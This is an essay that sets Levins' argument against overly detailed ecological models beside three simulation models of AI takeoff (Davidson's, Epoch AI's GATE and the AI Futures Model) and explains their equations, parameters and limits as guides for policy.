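# Simulation models of AI takeoff and economic impact: Levins' objection to models with too many parameters, and what such models can tell policymakers

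## Levins' argument against fully detailed models

A simulation model of AI takeoff is a computer program that uses assumptions about computing power, algorithms, investment and automation to calculate how quickly AI might advance and how that would affect the economy. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating part of human cognitive work, or of AI research, to far exceeding human ability. Some models also represent policies, such as a cap on the computation a company may use to train one system, so that a government can compare outcomes with and without the policy. Many of the numbers in these models are guesses about events nobody has yet observed, which raises the question of whether the models can guide decisions about AI.

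Ecologists debated a similar question in the 1960s, when computers first let them attempt very large models of nature. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966), Richard Levins argued against copying a system in full detail. His argument concerned one way of building models and is easiest to follow using a very small model.

### Parameters, structural assumptions and simulations

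Let N be the number of animals in a population. The simplest equation for its growth is

dN/dt = rN

where dN/dt is the rate at which the population changes and r is the growth rate per animal. The growth rate r is a parameter, a number that the modeller fixes before running the model. The equation also contains a structural assumption, which is a choice about which quantities a model contains and what equations link them. Here the assumption is that growth depends on the number of animals and on nothing else.

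A computer simulates the population by starting from some value of N and applying the equation repeatedly in small steps. Starting with 100 animals, an r of 0.1 per year and one-year steps, it gives 110 animals after one year, 121 after two and about 11,700 after fifty. If r is 0.12 instead, it gives about 28,900 after fifty years, so a modest error in one parameter more than doubles the answer.

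Now suppose that the animals get in each other's way. A modeller can add a term for crowding:

dN/dt = rN + aN²

with a negative number for a. If r is 0.1 and a is −0.0001, the population climbs to 1,000 and stays there. No positive value of r in the equation without crowding produces a population that levels off, so better measurement of r would never have revealed the mistake. Models of AI takeoff have the same two ingredients on a larger scale. The computation needed to automate all human tasks is a parameter, for example, and the decision to let research speed depend on experiments as well as on researchers is a structural assumption.

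### The brute-force model and three objections to it

Levins wrote when two branches of population biology were merging. Population geneticists followed gene frequencies in a single species and usually assumed a constant environment. Population ecologists followed many species at once, with their ages and densities, in an environment that could vary, but they treated each species as genetically uniform. Both assumptions now looked unsafe because evolution and changes in population size were found to happen over overlapping timescales. For instance, insects were evolving resistance to DDT during the same period in which ecologists were counting them.

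Levins made three brief objections to what he called the naive, brute-force approach of building a mathematical model that reflects the complexity of the system one to one. He thought this might take 100 partial differential equations with time lags. Such equations can follow change along several dimensions together, such as time and age, and the time lags make today's change depend on past conditions. Biologists would have to measure hundreds of parameters, solve the equations to get numerical predictions and then check the predictions against nature.

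Levins' objection about measurement is that there are too many parameters, some are only vaguely defined, and many would each take a lifetime to measure. A community of 30 species has 30 × 30 = 900 coefficients for the effect of each species on every other and on itself, and 27,000 if each effect also depends on which third species is present. More money and more biologists would help with the number of parameters and the slow measurements, but not with a parameter that nobody has properly defined, because there is no fixed quantity to measure.

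Levins' next objection was that the equations would be too hard to solve. Mathematicians solve an equation analytically by finding a formula for the answer. The growth equation without crowding has such a formula: the population at time t is its starting size multiplied by e to the power rt. The brute-force model would have none, and Levins thought that solving it numerically, step by step, would exceed the capacity of even good computers. Of the three objections, this one has lost the most force over time. Ecologists now run simulations that follow every animal separately, and they can learn a good deal about a model that has no formula by running it many times with different inputs.

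The remaining objection is the one that people quote. Even if someone solved the equations, the answer would be an expression made of "quotients of sums of products of parameters" and, in Levins' words, "would have no meaning for us". A model of two competing species already shows what he had in mind. Let r₁ and r₂ be their growth rates and let a₁₂ stand for how strongly species 2 holds back species 1, and so on for the other pairs. When both populations have settled down, the size of species 1 is

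N₁ = (r₁a₂₂ − r₂a₁₂) / (a₁₁a₂₂ − a₁₂a₂₁)

A biologist can still understand that formula. Species 1 does better if it grows fast and worse if species 2 grows fast and strongly suppresses it. With ten species, however, the denominator written out in full is a sum of 3,628,800 products of ten parameters each, and nobody could tell from it why a species is rare. A computer can calculate a number instead, which is easier to handle but explains even less. Good notation helps somewhat. The 900 coefficients of the 30-species community fit into one table, and a biologist who understands one entry understands what they all represent, but she may still not know why the model gave its answer.

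These objections are independent of one another. A faster computer can solve the equations, but it doesn't help with measuring the parameters or understanding the results. Even with perfect measurements, the results would still be impossible to interpret, and a model that is easy to interpret might rest on made-up numbers.

Levins was arguing against Kenneth Watt, a mathematical ecologist who had worked on spruce budworm outbreaks in northern Ontario and was a leading advocate of systems ecology. Watt wanted ecologists to measure every variable that might matter, use statistics to find the ones that did, and build those into a computer model that would show how to manage the real system for human benefit. This approach appealed to politicians. Between 1970 and 1974 the US Congress gave $40 million to the American part of the International Biological Program, which included five large studies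 with computer models of whole ecosystems. In a 1968 review of a book by Watt, Levins complained that premature computing can lead people to confuse numbers with knowledge.

### Generality, realism and precision

It would be easy to take all this as a plea for small models. Levins drew a different conclusion, which was that biologists need several kinds of model because no single one can have every virtue. He named three virtues: generality, realism and precision. He gave no definitions, but the usual reading is that a model is more general if it applies to more systems, more realistic if it represents more of the causes at work, and more precise if it specifies its quantities more finely. A modeller would like to maximise all three and, he wrote, "this cannot be done". He saw his colleagues following three strategies:

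- Some gave up generality. Fishery biologists, Watt among them, kept only the parameters that mattered for the short-term behaviour of one organism, measured those fairly accurately and ended with precise predictions that they could test in that one situation.
- Some gave up realism. Physicists who had moved into biology liked general equations with exact solutions, such as Volterra's equations for predators and prey, which leave out time lags and the effect of a species' own density on its growth. They hoped that the errors would cancel, much as engineers hope when they ignore friction.
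- Levins himself and Robert MacArthur gave up precision. They often specified only that one quantity rises or falls with another, and so their predictions were also comparisons, for instance between tropical and temperate species.

So the 1966 essay treats Watt's strategy as legitimate, but Levins rejected the hope that modelers could avoid the choice by adding detail.

Levins also held that the right amount of detail depends on the question. The founders of population genetics, Haldane, Fisher and Wright, assumed a constant environment, though they knew that environments change. They wanted to find out whether weak natural selection could account for evolution. If the strength of selection varies between 0.001 and 0.01, its effect lies between the effects of those two constant values, so a varying environment would have complicated their model without changing the answer. By the 1960s biologists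 were asking about varying environments, so the assumption was no longer suitable.

### Robust results and sufficient parameters

If every model contains false simplifications, a biologist needs a way to tell whether a conclusion comes from the biology or from the simplifications. Levins proposed studying the same problem with several models that simplify in different ways but share a biological core. When the models all lead to similar conclusions, he called the result a robust theorem, and he described truth reached this way as "the intersection of independent lies".

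Levins' example is a theorem about niche breadth, the range of conditions in which a species does well. According to the theorem, species in an uncertain environment evolve broad niches and tend towards polymorphism, the presence of several distinct forms in one population. He derived the theorem in three ways.

One model has two habitats, and each type of animal has fitness W₁ in the first and W₂ in the second. Habitat 1 makes up a share p of the environment. If the habitats lie next to each other in small patches, so that every animal experiences both, a population grows by a factor of pW₁ + (1 − p)W₂ each generation. If the whole environment switches between the two from generation to generation, the long-run factor is W₁ᵖ × W₂¹⁻ᵖ, because growth factors multiply across generations.

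Some invented numbers show how much hangs on this. Suppose that each of two specialist types triples in its own habitat and shrinks to a fifth in the other, and that p is 0.6. In the patchy environment the habitat-1 specialist grows by 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 1.88 per generation, while a population that stays half one type and half the other grows by 1.6. The specialist wins. In the environment that changes over time the specialist grows by 3 to the power 0.6 times 0.2 to the power 0.4, or about 1.02, while the mixed population still grows by 1.6. The mixture now wins easily. (If the two habitats are similar enough for one intermediate type to do well in both, that type beats the others in either case.)

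Another model replaces the two habitats with a continuous range of environments and fixes the total fitness that a species can spread across them. In a fluctuating environment, the best distribution of fitness matches how often each condition occurs, so more variation means a flatter curve and a broader niche. Neither model includes genetics, so Levins added one with a single gene in two variants, where the rules of inheritance limit which mixtures are possible. He again found that polymorphism can be the best strategy when the environment is uncertain and varied enough.

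Levins contrasted this with a result that fails the test. In the logistic equation, dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K, a population x grows towards a ceiling K set by the environment. According to Levins, this equation can be used to show that a high growth rate r leads to a smaller average population. He traced this result to an accident of the algebra. A high r speeds up recovery when the population is below K, but it also speeds up the crash when the population is above K, which nobody who defined r as a growth rate intended. The conclusion can reverse if a term px is subtracted for animals lost to outside predators. With K constant, the population then settles at K(1 − p/r), which rises with r. The biologist Egbert Leigh had derived the original conclusion from a quite different set of equations, with many species and no ceiling K. Levins still judged the theorem fragile, because r had the same unintended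 property in both models.

Comparing models also showed Levins how to simplify them. Variation over time, patchiness, low productivity and the way an animal hunts all affected niche breadth by making the environment more uncertain, so a modeller who knows the uncertainty can leave out the four separate causes. Levins used the term "sufficient parameter" for a higher-level quantity like this, which contains most of the useful information in many lower-level ones. The most familiar example is fitness, which stands in for all the physiological interactions of an animal's genes.

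A sufficient parameter loses information because many different situations can give it the same value. A high uncertainty, for example, doesn't show whether the environment was patchy or unproductive. Researchers also have to choose how to measure the parameter. Levins offered two formulas for niche breadth and applied both to fruit flies from 21 collections in Puerto Rico. *Drosophila melanogaster* had a broader niche than a species he labelled X6 under one formula (14.4 to 13.9) but a narrower niche under the other (10.5 to 12.0). He thought there was no fact about which formula was true and recommended reporting both.

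### Orzack and Sober's criticism, and Levins' reply

In *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building* (1993), the biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober criticized both the trade-off and the appeal to robustness. They objected that Levins had neither defined his three virtues nor shown why they should conflict. They defined one model as more general than another if it applies to more real systems, and as more realistic if it accounts for more of the variables that have an effect. They then compared two equations introduced earlier, rN and rN + aN². Setting a to zero turns the longer equation into the shorter one, so the longer equation covers every case the shorter one does and more. It is also more realistic, because it accounts for crowding, and it gives exact predictions once a biologist has fitted both parameters. If adding a single term can improve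 a model in every respect, the trade-off is not necessary.

Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, replied that he had never denied that a poor model can improve in every way at once. He claimed that nobody can maximise all three virtues together, and that the conflict appears only as a model nears the limit of what is possible at the time, when improving one virtue weakens another. He asked why anyone would ever stop adding terms if extra terms always helped on every count.

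Levins also objected to treating zero as just another number. Biologists test whether the crowding term, a, differs from zero, not whether it differs from −0.017, because they are deciding between two accounts of how the population works. With a growth rate r of 0.1, a population grows without limit if there is no crowding term, but a term of only −0.000001 stops it at 100,000. A model that contains every possible predator and competitor, most of them with an effect of zero, is general only in a formal sense, because someone still has to check whether each of those effects is zero.

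More detail can even make a model less realistic. In Levins' example, a model in which plant growth depends on "nutrients" is vague but true. Replacing "nutrients" with zinc and magnesium adds detail, but a model that names specific nutrients is seriously wrong if it leaves out nitrogen, phosphorus and potassium. Modellers risk the same error when they split a broad quantity into only the few components for which they have data.

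On robustness, Orzack and Sober argued that if several models all imply a result and one of them is true, the result is true. If all the models are false, or if nobody knows whether any of them is true, their agreement proves nothing. They concluded that the idea of robustness "lacks proper definition" (quoted in Bycroft 2010, *Going Outside the Model*).

Levins thought that they had mistaken the form of the argument, because they sorted whole models into true and false when most models are partly each. Let C be the core that all the models share and let V₁, V₂ and so on be the parts that vary, which modellers put in for convenience or because they might hold in some cases. Suppose that the result R follows from C together with V₁, also from C together with V₂, and so on down the list. Then Levins could write

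C and (V₁ or V₂ or V₃ or …) implies R

If the list of V's covers every admissible alternative, one of them must hold, so C alone implies R. If the list is incomplete, confidence that C implies R grows with the range of alternatives the list covers. In both cases, R is only as credible as C.

The logic is sound, and it answers the charge that robustness is a way to reach truth without observation, since observation has to support C. But the method's requirements are hard to meet. Modellers rarely know that their list of alternatives is complete, and they tend to choose alternatives that are easy to work with. An error in the shared core also goes undetected however many models agree, as it did with the growth rate r. Plutynski (2004), in *Strategies of Model Building in Population Genetics*, defended Levins and claimed only that robustness gives "if not confirmation, then something near enough".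 That seems about right when biologists have independent evidence for the core.

In the reply, Levins also wrote that the very large and complex models of biomes, the world economy and epidemics "have not been conspicuously more precise in their predictions than simpler models". He gave two reasons. The first is that some of the variables modellers add are hard to measure, such as the behaviour of medical bureaucracies during an epidemic. The second is that in many models the outcome becomes more sensitive to the parameters as complexity increases, so predictions can get worse even when every new parameter is measured as well as the old ones. These reasons are plausible, but he cited no comparison of forecasts, so the remark is an experienced modeller's opinion.

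Critics and defenders also disagreed about what kind of claim the trade-off is. Odenbaugh (2003), in *Complex Systems, Trade-Offs, and Theoretical Population Biology*, read it as pragmatic: biological systems are complex and human abilities are limited, so modellers have to choose. A counterexample about the formal properties of two equations does not refute that kind of claim. Orzack, in *What, If Anything, Is "The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology?"* (2005), still maintained that the trade-off is logically incoherent and gives modellers no useful guidance. Matthewson and Weisberg, in *The Structure of Tradeoffs in Model Building* (2009), separated three claims that the word "trade-off" had covered: that more of one virtue always means less of another, that nobody can increase both together, and that nobody can maximise both together. They named the third claim after Levins.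 It is the weakest of the three and the one he had defended in 1993.

On the pragmatic reading, the argument weakens as computers and measurements improve, so anyone using it against a particular model has to show that the limits still apply to that model. The limit on measurement has eased the least of those in the 1966 essay.

### Climate models as a precedent, and the conditions for AI

The argument has already spread from ecology to climate science. Today's most detailed climate models face all three of Levins' 1966 objections. They need more data than anyone can collect, their resolution depends on the available computing time, and no single modeller can follow everything they do. They also contain deliberately false assumptions that make the calculation possible. Pirtle and colleagues (2010), who cite Levins on this point, mention a well-known climate model in which the land is only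 3.5 metres deep. They describe how challenging it is for modellers and policymakers to understand how such limits affect a model's relation to reality.

Climate scientists kept their large models, but they run groups of them side by side, compare them with statistical models based on past data, and maintain a hierarchy of simpler models in which they can trace causes to effects. This is close to what Levins recommended when he wrote that a satisfactory theory is usually a cluster of models, some of them alternatives and some nested, so that one model explains a number that another takes as given. Researchers disagree about whether climate science has the balance right. Baldissera Pacchetti, Jebeile and Thompson (2024), in *For a Pluralism of Climate Modeling Strategies*, argue that too much effort and money goes into increasing resolution and complexity, and that dividing resources more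 equally among strategies would serve the field better.

The precedent of climate models applies only partly to AI. Climate models involve guesswork about clouds, but they start from equations for heat and fluid motion that physicists had tested long before the models existed. Nobody has comparably well-tested equations for the progress of AI research.

Levins' argument would hold for AI models only if several conditions were met. Some of their parameters would have to be impossible to measure before the decision that depends on them, or so loosely defined that researchers could not agree on what to measure. Those parameters would also have to affect the results enough for a bad guess to matter. The objection about solving the equations would apply only to a model too slow to run many thousands of times, not to a program that finishes in seconds on a laptop. The objection about meaning would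 apply if neither the modellers nor the officials they advise could say which assumptions had produced a given result. The remark about biomes and epidemics adds another condition, that a model with far fewer parameters would have to answer the same policy question about as well. If it could not, the detail would be worth having even with some of the numbers guessed.

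## How the large AI simulations work

Three large simulation models of AI progress are Tom Davidson's takeoff model (2023), GATE (2025), built by the research group Epoch AI, and the AI Futures Model, which the forecasting group AI Futures Project released in December 2025 and revised in 2026. All three treat AI progress as the result of more computation and better algorithms, and include a feedback loop in which better AI helps produce still better AI. In Davidson's model and GATE, this loop runs through the whole economy, while the AI Futures Model follows one leading AI company.

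### Effective compute and takeoff

Training an AI system takes a vast number of arithmetic operations, usually counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Systems trained with more operations tend to be more capable, but algorithms also improve, so a given level of performance takes fewer operations each year. Effective compute combines the two effects by multiplying the number of operations in a training run by how much more efficient algorithms have become since a base year. For example, if the same performance takes a tenth as many operations in 2025 as in the base year 2020, a 2025 training run of 10²⁵ operations has an effective compute of 10²⁶.

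Davidson, writing for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, split the number of operations into a price and a budget:

effective compute of the largest training run = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Effective compute is the product of software (the quality of the algorithms), FLOP per dollar (which depends on the chips) and the developer's spending, so moderate gains in each produce a large gain overall. If algorithms become twice as good in a year, FLOP per dollar rises 1.3-fold, and the developer spends three times as much, effective compute grows 7.8-fold.

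Effective compute is a sufficient parameter in Levins' sense, and Epoch AI's paper on its model, *GATE* (2025), calls it a "sufficient statistic". The measure hides some differences that matter. Some calculations have to run one after another, so extra chips don't speed them up, and a single total doesn't show how many there are. An algorithm that reduces the compute needed for existing abilities also counts the same as one that makes new abilities possible. Epoch AI acknowledges both problems but keeps the concept because it has worked well enough in practice. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project wrote that treating training compute as one number that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught", although its own model still relies on such a number.

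Researchers also define "takeoff" differently, measuring it between different start and end points. Davidson measured the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" meant that organisations would profit from the change and could make it within a year if they gave it priority. He called the 20% threshold fairly arbitrary, but 5% might reflect a single success such as automated driving, and by 50% AI might already have transformed the economy. Other writers measure from human-level AI to superintelligence, and the AI Futures Project usually starts when AI has automated coding. A forecast of a three-year takeoff is therefore hard to interpret unless the forecaster names the start and end points.

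### Davidson's 2023 model

Davidson assumed that, given enough compute, developers could have trained AI for every cognitive task with the methods of 2020. He then estimated how many times more effective compute they need for AI that can do all cognitive tasks than for AI that can do 20% of them. His best guess for this gap was 10,000 times, though he found anything from ten times to 100 million times plausible.

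The length of takeoff depends on how quickly developers cross that gap. In a rough calculation with growing human investment and no help from AI, they cover about half an order of magnitude per year, so takeoff lasts eight years. A more careful simulation of human investment included further bottlenecks and gave about twelve years. Davidson then let AI take over tasks in software research, hardware research and the wider economy, which sped up research and made the economy richer, so more could be spent on training. This feedback loop cut the estimate from about twelve years to about five.

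Those figures came from single runs with his best-guess parameters. He also did a Monte Carlo analysis, running the model many times with parameter values drawn at random from plausible ranges each time, and reported the spread of results. Among the runs that reached full automation by 2100, the median takeoff lasted 2.9 years, and the middle 80% lasted between 0.8 and 12.5 years.

Later modellers either simplified this framework or expanded it. The small model in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* begins after AI has automated AI research. It leaves out the economy, holds the amount of compute fixed and has three key parameters, including the initial speed-up in software progress and the returns to further software research. Epoch AI, whose programmers had written the code for Davidson's model, modelled the economy in more detail.

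### GATE: from investment to effective compute

GATE is an integrated assessment model, which combines modules from several disciplines in one simulation. The AI development module turns money into effective compute. The automation module turns that compute into work that people used to do, and the macroeconomic module turns that work into economic output. Part of the output goes back into AI, and the cycle repeats.

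Money can improve AI in three ways in this model: it can buy chips, pay for research on better chips, or pay for research on better algorithms. Let H be hardware efficiency, the number of operations per year that a dollar's worth of chips can perform, and let R be yearly spending on hardware research. The equation for progress is

growth rate of H = θ × R^λ / H^φ

Software efficiency, S, follows an equation of the same form with its own three parameters. Economists developed this form to describe how research spending produces technological progress in general. The parameter θ sets the overall productivity of research. The exponent λ sets how much the growth rate rises with spending. If λ is 0.5, spending has to quadruple for the growth rate to double, perhaps because research teams duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ sets how the growth rate changes as the technology matures. If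 φ is also 0.5, the growth rate halves each time efficiency quadruples, because researchers have already found the easier improvements.

With constant spending and a positive φ, progress gradually slows. But suppose AI enriches the economy enough that research spending rises in proportion to efficiency. Replacing R with H turns the right-hand side into θ × H^(λ−φ). Each improvement then makes the next one come faster if λ is larger than φ, but progress slows despite the growing budgets if φ is larger. GATE is more complicated than this, but the example shows how the same equation can produce either accelerating or slowing progress, depending on two exponents.

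Neither chips nor algorithms can improve forever, so GATE multiplies each growth rate by a term that falls from 1 to 0 as efficiency approaches a ceiling. The term depends on the logarithm of efficiency. If the ceiling is 10,000 times the starting level, the term halves the growth rate by the time efficiency has risen 100-fold.

A better algorithm helps every chip already in a data centre, while a better chip design helps only those who buy new chips. GATE keeps track of this difference. Let C be the world's stock of effective compute, δ the share of chips that wear out or become obsolete each year, and I the effective investment in new chips. Then

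dC/dt = C × (growth rate of S) − δC + I × H × S

The software term applies to the whole stock, and H appears only in the term for new chips.

In GATE, the cost of those chips rises steeply with the speed of expansion, because factories for advanced chips take years to build. If the exponent in the cost formula is 4, adding chips fast enough to double the stock within the model's adjustment time costs 3.75 times as much per chip as adding them very slowly. GATE also includes a physical limit on computation, because chips give off heat and the Earth can shed only so much of it. Usable compute is Q / (1 + Q/M), where Q is the physical stock and M is the limit. The correction is negligible when Q is much smaller than M, and it halves usable compute when Q equals M.

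Developers then divide their compute between training new systems and running existing ones (inference). The two can partly replace each other, since a system that works longer on a problem may solve it as well as one trained with more compute. GATE multiplies the effective compute of the largest training run by ι^(1/m), where ι is the amount of extra inference. If m is 2, a 100-fold increase in inference has the same effect as a tenfold increase in training. GATE caps ι so that small systems cannot do everything just by running for longer.

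### GATE: from effective compute to automated work

GATE arranges all the labour tasks in the economy along a line from the easiest to automate to the hardest. AI can perform a fraction f of them, and f depends only on the effective compute of the largest training run, including the boost from extra inference. Up to a threshold C₀, the fraction stays at its initial value f₀. It reaches 1 at a level T, the effective compute needed to automate everything. Between those levels, with C now standing for the boosted training run, the task-automation function is

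f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × log(C/C₀) / log(T/C₀)

This is a straight line if the horizontal axis shows factors of ten. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI starts with 10% of tasks, that the threshold is 10³⁰ operations and that full automation takes 10³⁶. With each tenfold increase between them, AI can do another 15% of tasks, so it can do 55% at 10³³. A narrower gap between C₀ and T makes automation more abrupt, so a user of GATE chooses a sudden or gradual takeoff by setting that gap.

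The function also makes a strong structural assumption that AI can do any kind of work with enough effective compute. In a GATE run, automation can still stop short of 100% if effective compute stops growing or the economy stops investing in larger training runs. Epoch AI notes that other functions would fit into the same framework, so a critic could replace this one without rebuilding the model.

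GATE models both whether AI can do a task and how much AI is available to do it. For each task, it divides the compute available for running AI by the compute needed to match one human worker, which gives the number of "digital workers". The compute per worker rises exponentially along the line of tasks. Tasks that are slightly too hard for the current system carry a further compute penalty, set by m. If m is 2 and a task calls for a training run ten times larger than any so far, AI can still do it, but running it takes 100 times the normal compute.

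Epoch AI's model can make either of two extreme assumptions about people whose tasks AI has taken over. By default, they move immediately to tasks that AI can't yet do. In the alternative setting, they can do only their old task, so they can't take on the work that remains. Real labour markets lie in between, but Epoch AI left out intermediate cases because they would make the model much harder to solve.

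### GATE: the economy and its planner

The macroeconomic module combines work on all tasks into one quantity of labour. Its most important parameter is ρ, which describes how well plenty of one task makes up for a shortage of another. In GATE, ρ is always negative, so shortages hurt. If AI performs a fraction f of tasks in unlimited quantities and nobody changes jobs, the total quantity of labour grows by a factor of

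(1 − f)^(1/ρ)

With ρ at −0.5, unlimited AI work on a third of all tasks raises this quantity only 2.25-fold, because the other two-thirds limit it. If the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, it rises about 3.4-fold. Automating 90% of tasks raises it 100-fold even if no workers move, and once AI can do every task, the limit disappears. This is why GATE can produce modest growth for years and then very fast growth near full automation.

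Output is then

Y = A × L^(1−α−μ) × K^α × F^μ

where L is the combined labour of people and AI, K is ordinary capital such as buildings and machines, and F is anything in fixed supply, such as land. The exponents say how much each contributes. A is the general level of technology, and GATE holds it constant. AI in this model can therefore do the work of a chemist or an engineer, but it can't discover anything that makes the rest of the economy more productive. Epoch AI thinks that this may make the growth results too low.

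Somebody has to decide how much of Y goes back into AI. In GATE that is a single imaginary planner who runs the world economy for the benefit of its households. Each year the planner divides output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips, hardware research and software research, and divides compute between training and inference. The aim is to maximise the sum, over all future years, of

(number of people) × (value of consumption per person) × (discount for delay)

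An extra $1,000 of consumption counts for less the richer people are. If the planner expects AI to make the future much richer, it has a reason to invest now, because the returns are high, but also a reason to consume now, because future people will need the money less.

The computer searches for the planner's best path by starting with a guess and repeatedly adjusting it in whatever direction improves the total, because no formula gives the answer directly. In a typical run it looks 160 years ahead, with five free choices per year, and so adjusts 800 numbers at once. It then reports the first 80 years. The results appear on the website as the user changes the parameters, so Levins' worry about unsolvable equations has mostly gone. Part of the problem remains, because the search can stop at a path that isn't the best one, and some extreme parameter values make it fail. In its documentation,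 Epoch AI advises anyone who gets a strange result to change the parameters slightly and see whether the result jumps.

The planner is a fiction that let Epoch AI avoid guessing how AI companies will compete. It also means that GATE contains no rival firms, wages, prices or interest rates, so a government could not use it to predict what would happen to wages.

GATE's users can cap the size of training runs, tax chips, or tax and subsidise AI research. But in the basic version the planner already chooses the path that scores best on consumption, so a cap that changes the path can only lower the score. The score doesn't include any reduction in the risk of accidents or misuse. GATE can help to estimate the consumption lost to such a cap, but anyone weighing that loss against safety has to get an estimate of the safety benefit from outside the model.

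### GATE: the add-ons and the parameter count

Two optional add-ons make the planner less perfect. One accounts for companies' tendency to spend too little on research. A company that discovers a better algorithm captures only part of the gain, because its competitors learn from it too. GATE models this by dividing the effect the planner expects from research spending by a number ξ. If ξ is 5, the planner chooses a plan as though only a fifth of every research dollar did any good. GATE then runs that plan through the true equations. Every year, research achieves more than the planner expected, but the planner never revises the plan.

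The other add-on makes the planner unsure how far automation will go. The user supplies several versions of the task-automation function, which agree at first, but all except one level off before 100%. The planner gives each a probability. Suppose there are four versions, each with a probability of 25%. Three level off at 40%, 60% and 80%, and the fourth reaches 100%. Once AI has automated more than 40% of tasks, the planner drops the version that stopped there and gives the others a third each. Until then the planner invests more cautiously than one who knew the truth. In every run, though, the true version is the one that reaches 100%. The add-on therefore shows how doubts about full automation would affect investment, but not what would happen if automation did level off.

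(In the documentation, Epoch AI counts the option of keeping displaced workers in their old tasks as a third add-on.)

The main model in *GATE* has 35 adjustable parameters. The appendix lists 37 inputs in seven tables: twelve for the general economy, twelve for hardware and software research, and thirteen for compute and automation. Two of these, the initial software efficiency (1 by definition) and the initial stock of land and other fixed resources, have fixed values. Some of the other 35 are ordinary economic statistics, such as the size of the labour force, while others are guesses, such as the effective compute needed to automate everything. The add-ons have five more inputs, two of which are lists with an entry for each version of the task-automation function.

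In its documentation, Epoch AI calls GATE's results conditional forecasts rather than its own forecast of the future. It recommends using the model to study the general pattern of events, since the exact numbers are much less reliable. It also lists many things the model leaves out. GATE doesn't include data as an input, so AI in the model can't run short of it. In the model, manual and cognitive tasks are equally suitable for automation, no new kinds of work appear, and no law reserves jobs such as judge for humans.

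### The AI Futures Model: automating coding

The AI Futures Model is narrower in scope than GATE but about as detailed. It had 33 parameters in February 2026, according to *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In it, Thomas Kwa offered an alternative model with eight parameters.

The user supplies forecasts of how many chips and human staff a leading AI company will have, and the model calculates how fast the company's software improves. Nobody in it chooses how much to invest. The equation for software efficiency resembles the one in GATE:

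growth rate of S = research effort / S^β

The exponent β has the same role as φ and makes further progress harder as software improves. Research effort replaces research spending. It is the speed at which the company can carry out experiments multiplied by its skill at choosing and interpreting them, which the modellers call "research taste". Multiplying S by the compute in the training run gives effective compute. This determines how good AI is at coding and research, which in turn affects research effort.

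The simulation starts with coding. The share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against effective compute on a logarithmic scale. The curve's upper limit is slightly above 100%, but the share is capped at 100%, so AI reaches full automation at some finite level of effective compute. The model then combines human and AI coders in much the same way as GATE combines labour, with each unautomated task holding back the rest.

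Faster coding speeds up experiments, but only up to a point, because experiments also need chips. With suitable units for compute C and coding labour L, and after an adjustment for diminishing returns to each, the speed of experiments is

(αC^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where ρ is again negative and α is a weight between 0 and 1. As coding labour becomes unlimited, L^ρ shrinks to zero and the expression approaches α^(1/ρ) × C. If α is 0.5, ρ is −0.5 and both inputs start at 1, an infinite supply of free programmers makes experiments only four times as fast. A company in this position has plenty of code and is waiting for its computers.

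The first milestone is the Automated Coder, or AC. The definition in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) is the point at which a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The model has to locate this milestone on the scale of effective compute, and since August 2026 users have had three ways to do so:

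- **Time horizon.** METR measures how long the coding tasks that AI can complete would take a skilled person. The modellers extend that trend until it reaches a length that they think an AC would need.
- **Revenue.** They extend the relationship between AI capability and the leading company's revenue until it reaches a level that they would expect of a company with an AC.
- **Coding uplift.** This is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The user enters today's uplift and how fast it is growing. These numbers fix the S-shaped curve, and the curve then shows where AI becomes good enough to replace the human coders.

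The modellers give most weight to coding uplift, and they explain it with a simpler calculation that needs only three numbers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they assume uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals. For example, if uplift is 1.5 now and an AC corresponds to an uplift of 17, uplift minus 1 has to rise from 0.5 to 16, which takes five doublings. At six months per doubling, the AC would arrive in two and a half years. The full model gives similar dates, but also allows for changes in the growth of chips and staff and for AI's help with research along the way.

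### The AI Futures Model: research taste and self-improvement

Once AI has automated coding, the remaining human advantage is research taste, which the model measures in standard deviations above the median researcher at the company. AI's taste rises by a fixed number of standard deviations with each tenfold increase in effective compute, and each standard deviation multiplies the value of an experiment by the same factor. AI replaces the researchers it has overtaken, and the company's research taste is the average across the remaining researchers and the AI systems. At first this has little effect, because AI is replacing only the weakest researchers. Later everyone's work depends on AI judgement, and the average rises as fast as AI's taste does. When AI matches the taste of the best human researcher, the model reaches its next milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, which can do all AI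 research without people.

From there AI improves itself. Whether this leads to an explosion depends on a comparison much like the one between λ and φ in GATE. Hold compute and coding constant, and let research taste double m times for each doubling of effective compute. Research effort is then proportional to S^m, and the equation for software becomes

growth rate of S = constant × S^(m−β)

If m is greater than β, taste improves faster than research gets harder, and each doubling of software efficiency takes less time than the one before. With β at 0.7, each doubling takes 13% less time if m is 0.9 and 15% more if m is 0.5. In the December 2025 version, using the parameter ranges of Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, improvements in taste alone made doublings faster and faster in 38% of runs. The other runs often reached superintelligence too, because the company keeps getting more chips.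 In runs where doublings speed up, the acceleration ends when software nears a physical limit.

The final milestone, superintelligence, is also defined relative to humans. At virtually all cognitive tasks, the gap between a superintelligent AI and the best human has to be twice the gap between the best human and the median professional. The modellers say they convert research ability into general ability only very roughly, so the dates for this milestone are less reliable than those for the AC.

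A new algorithm is no use until a company has trained a system with it. Earlier versions skipped this step, but the August 2026 revision simulates the leading system's training run, which makes takeoff somewhat slower. The change also lets users test policies that reduce the compute available for AI development, which would delay both the training of each new system and the experiments behind it. As of late November 2026, the AI Futures Project had listed no newer revision on its blog.

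The forecasts come from Monte Carlo runs. Lifland and his colleagues Daniel Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead each choose a range for every parameter. Some parameters are correlated, so in a run where AI gets better at coding quickly, it is likely to get better at research quickly too. Each modeller also assigns weights to the three ways of locating the AC. The runs produce a probability distribution for the date of each milestone. Since August 2026 these dates have been conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it down.

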